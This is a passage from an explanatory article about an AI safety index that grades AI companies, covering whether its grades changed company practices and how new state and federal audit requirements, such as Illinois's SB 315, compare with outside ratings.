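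Outsiders can examine an open-weight model far more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website, and the index has no indicator that fully captures that benefit. But customers can remove an open-weight model's safety controls as well as add them, which is a serious problem if the model could help someone make a weapon. Openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's score of 0.33, because the company could publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy without changing how it releases models. Z.ai, which also releases open models, scored 0.88.

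Tegmark told AFP that he was very disappointed by Mistral's result and that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey. Mistral criticised the index to reporters but had not given reviewers its side.

### Have companies changed anything?

The raters hope that companies will improve to get better grades. Campos said in 2024 that the ratings might pressure companies to improve their internal processes. He also hoped that xAI, which had just scored 0 out of 5, would publish something on risk management within six months.

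xAI did publish a draft safety framework before SaferAI's next ratings, in which it scored 18%. However, it had already promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, months before SaferAI published anything. The bad score may have added some pressure, but nobody can tell how much.

The change most plausibly caused by the index is that companies disclosed more about their whistleblower policies. After the July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind shared details of its policy and Anthropic published its own in full. Tegmark cited Google DeepMind's disclosure to Kulp as an example of improvement. The index's heavy emphasis on whistleblowing probably drew the companies' attention to it, but California's SB 53, which includes protections for whistleblowers at large AI developers, became law in the same period and may have had more influence.

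Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He runs the organisation that publishes the index, and none of the companies has publicly confirmed his claim, though he may well be right. A statement from a company that it had changed a practice because of a grade would be much better evidence.

The index has not stopped companies from weakening commitments they found burdensome. Anthropic received a C+ twice in 2025, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It has not followed the institute's recommendation to reverse the change. A company gives up little by publishing a whistleblower policy, but it could lose its position in the market by promising to stop work, so it isn't surprising that the grades had more influence on whistleblower policies.

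There is also no obvious example of a company using its grade in marketing. Even if a C+ is too low to advertise, a company could still promote being ranked first for safety. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) would be a natural place for such a claim. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith" and promises concrete proof. She begins with what people have done with Claude, such as designing proteins and tracking an Ebola outbreak, rather than with outside ratings of the company.

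Anthropic may not need the endorsement. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that its share sale in November 2026, four months after the C+, was the largest ever and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors were presumably paying for its growth, and the middling safety grade didn't deter them.

### Lawmakers turn to audits

Examples of legislators or regulators citing a company's grade are hard to find, although a search could easily miss a remark in a hearing. The raters' own access to lawmakers is more visible. In September 2026, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Tegmark would join the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at a closed-door briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders was organising for members of both parties.

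Campos told Chow in 2024 that ratings would "fill a hole" for as long as governments weren't doing such assessments themselves. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the industry. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) traces state proposals for outside audits of AI companies back to the fight over that bill. New York legislators included an audit requirement in a bill the next year, but dropped it before their governor signed the bill into law.

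Illinois was the first state to succeed, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the day before the institute published its latest grades. Large developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

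McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the law also bars auditors from having any financial interest in the developer apart from their fee, which can't depend on the result. No rule this strict applies to the outside testers companies now hire. But the developer still pays the auditor, who may hope to get the work again next year. The institute's index doesn't have that problem, because companies don't pay for their grades.

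The federal government has acted faster but less firmly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 30 September 2026) reported a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreement covers five of the nine companies in the index, including xAI, which had stopped answering the institute's questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reported that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, had set a deadline of 31 December for companies to hire external safety auditors.

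Each company is also due to set up an internal safety monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). It then has until 31 January, a month after its deadline for hiring the auditor, to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for an auditor to finish.

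The companies may also struggle to find good auditors that quickly. Irwin reports that too few people have the right mix of technical and legal skills to staff a demanding system. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask". A company in a hurry could meet the deadline by hiring a compliance firm that knows very little about AI.

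### What an auditor could see

An auditor's main advantage is access. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an Illinois developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. This lets the auditor check what the developer did instead of relying on its account, though the developer can impose security and confidentiality rules.

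| Question | What a rater can use | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the tests it promised? | Published reports and survey answers | Full test records, including redacted results |
| Did it follow its own rules before a release? | The written policy, leaks and news stories | Records of who approved the release, and on what evidence |
| Did it protect its models from theft as promised? | General descriptions of security | Security logs and reports of past incidents |
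| Did it act on employees' warnings? | The whistleblower policy and public complaints | Records of internal reports and investigations |

If a company promised that a safety committee would review every new model, then skipped the review to meet a launch date, raters would probably still give it credit for the promise. An auditor could discover the missing review by asking for the committee's minutes.

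An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this as confirming compliance with the companies' "own standards", and Irwin calls it a fairly light requirement, though stronger than any before it. A company that promises little could pass easily. An audit of Anthropic's compliance with its current Responsible Scaling Policy couldn't fault the company for breaking its old promise to pause, because the policy no longer includes it. The index panel, however, criticised Anthropic for removing the promise.

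A company could therefore pass its audit and still deserve an F, or earn a B- for an excellent policy that it ignores. Someone deciding whether to trust the company would want to know whether its promises are good enough, which raters try to judge, and whether it keeps them.

Some lawmakers want official inspectors to assess AI companies' safety as well as their compliance. A Massachusetts bill would supplement annual compliance audits with independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin quotes strong praise for the bill from Encode, the campaign group whose founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on the index panel. In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act would have had auditors assess whether the largest developers' practices were good enough and whether the developers followed them. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies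 to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main federal bills, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.
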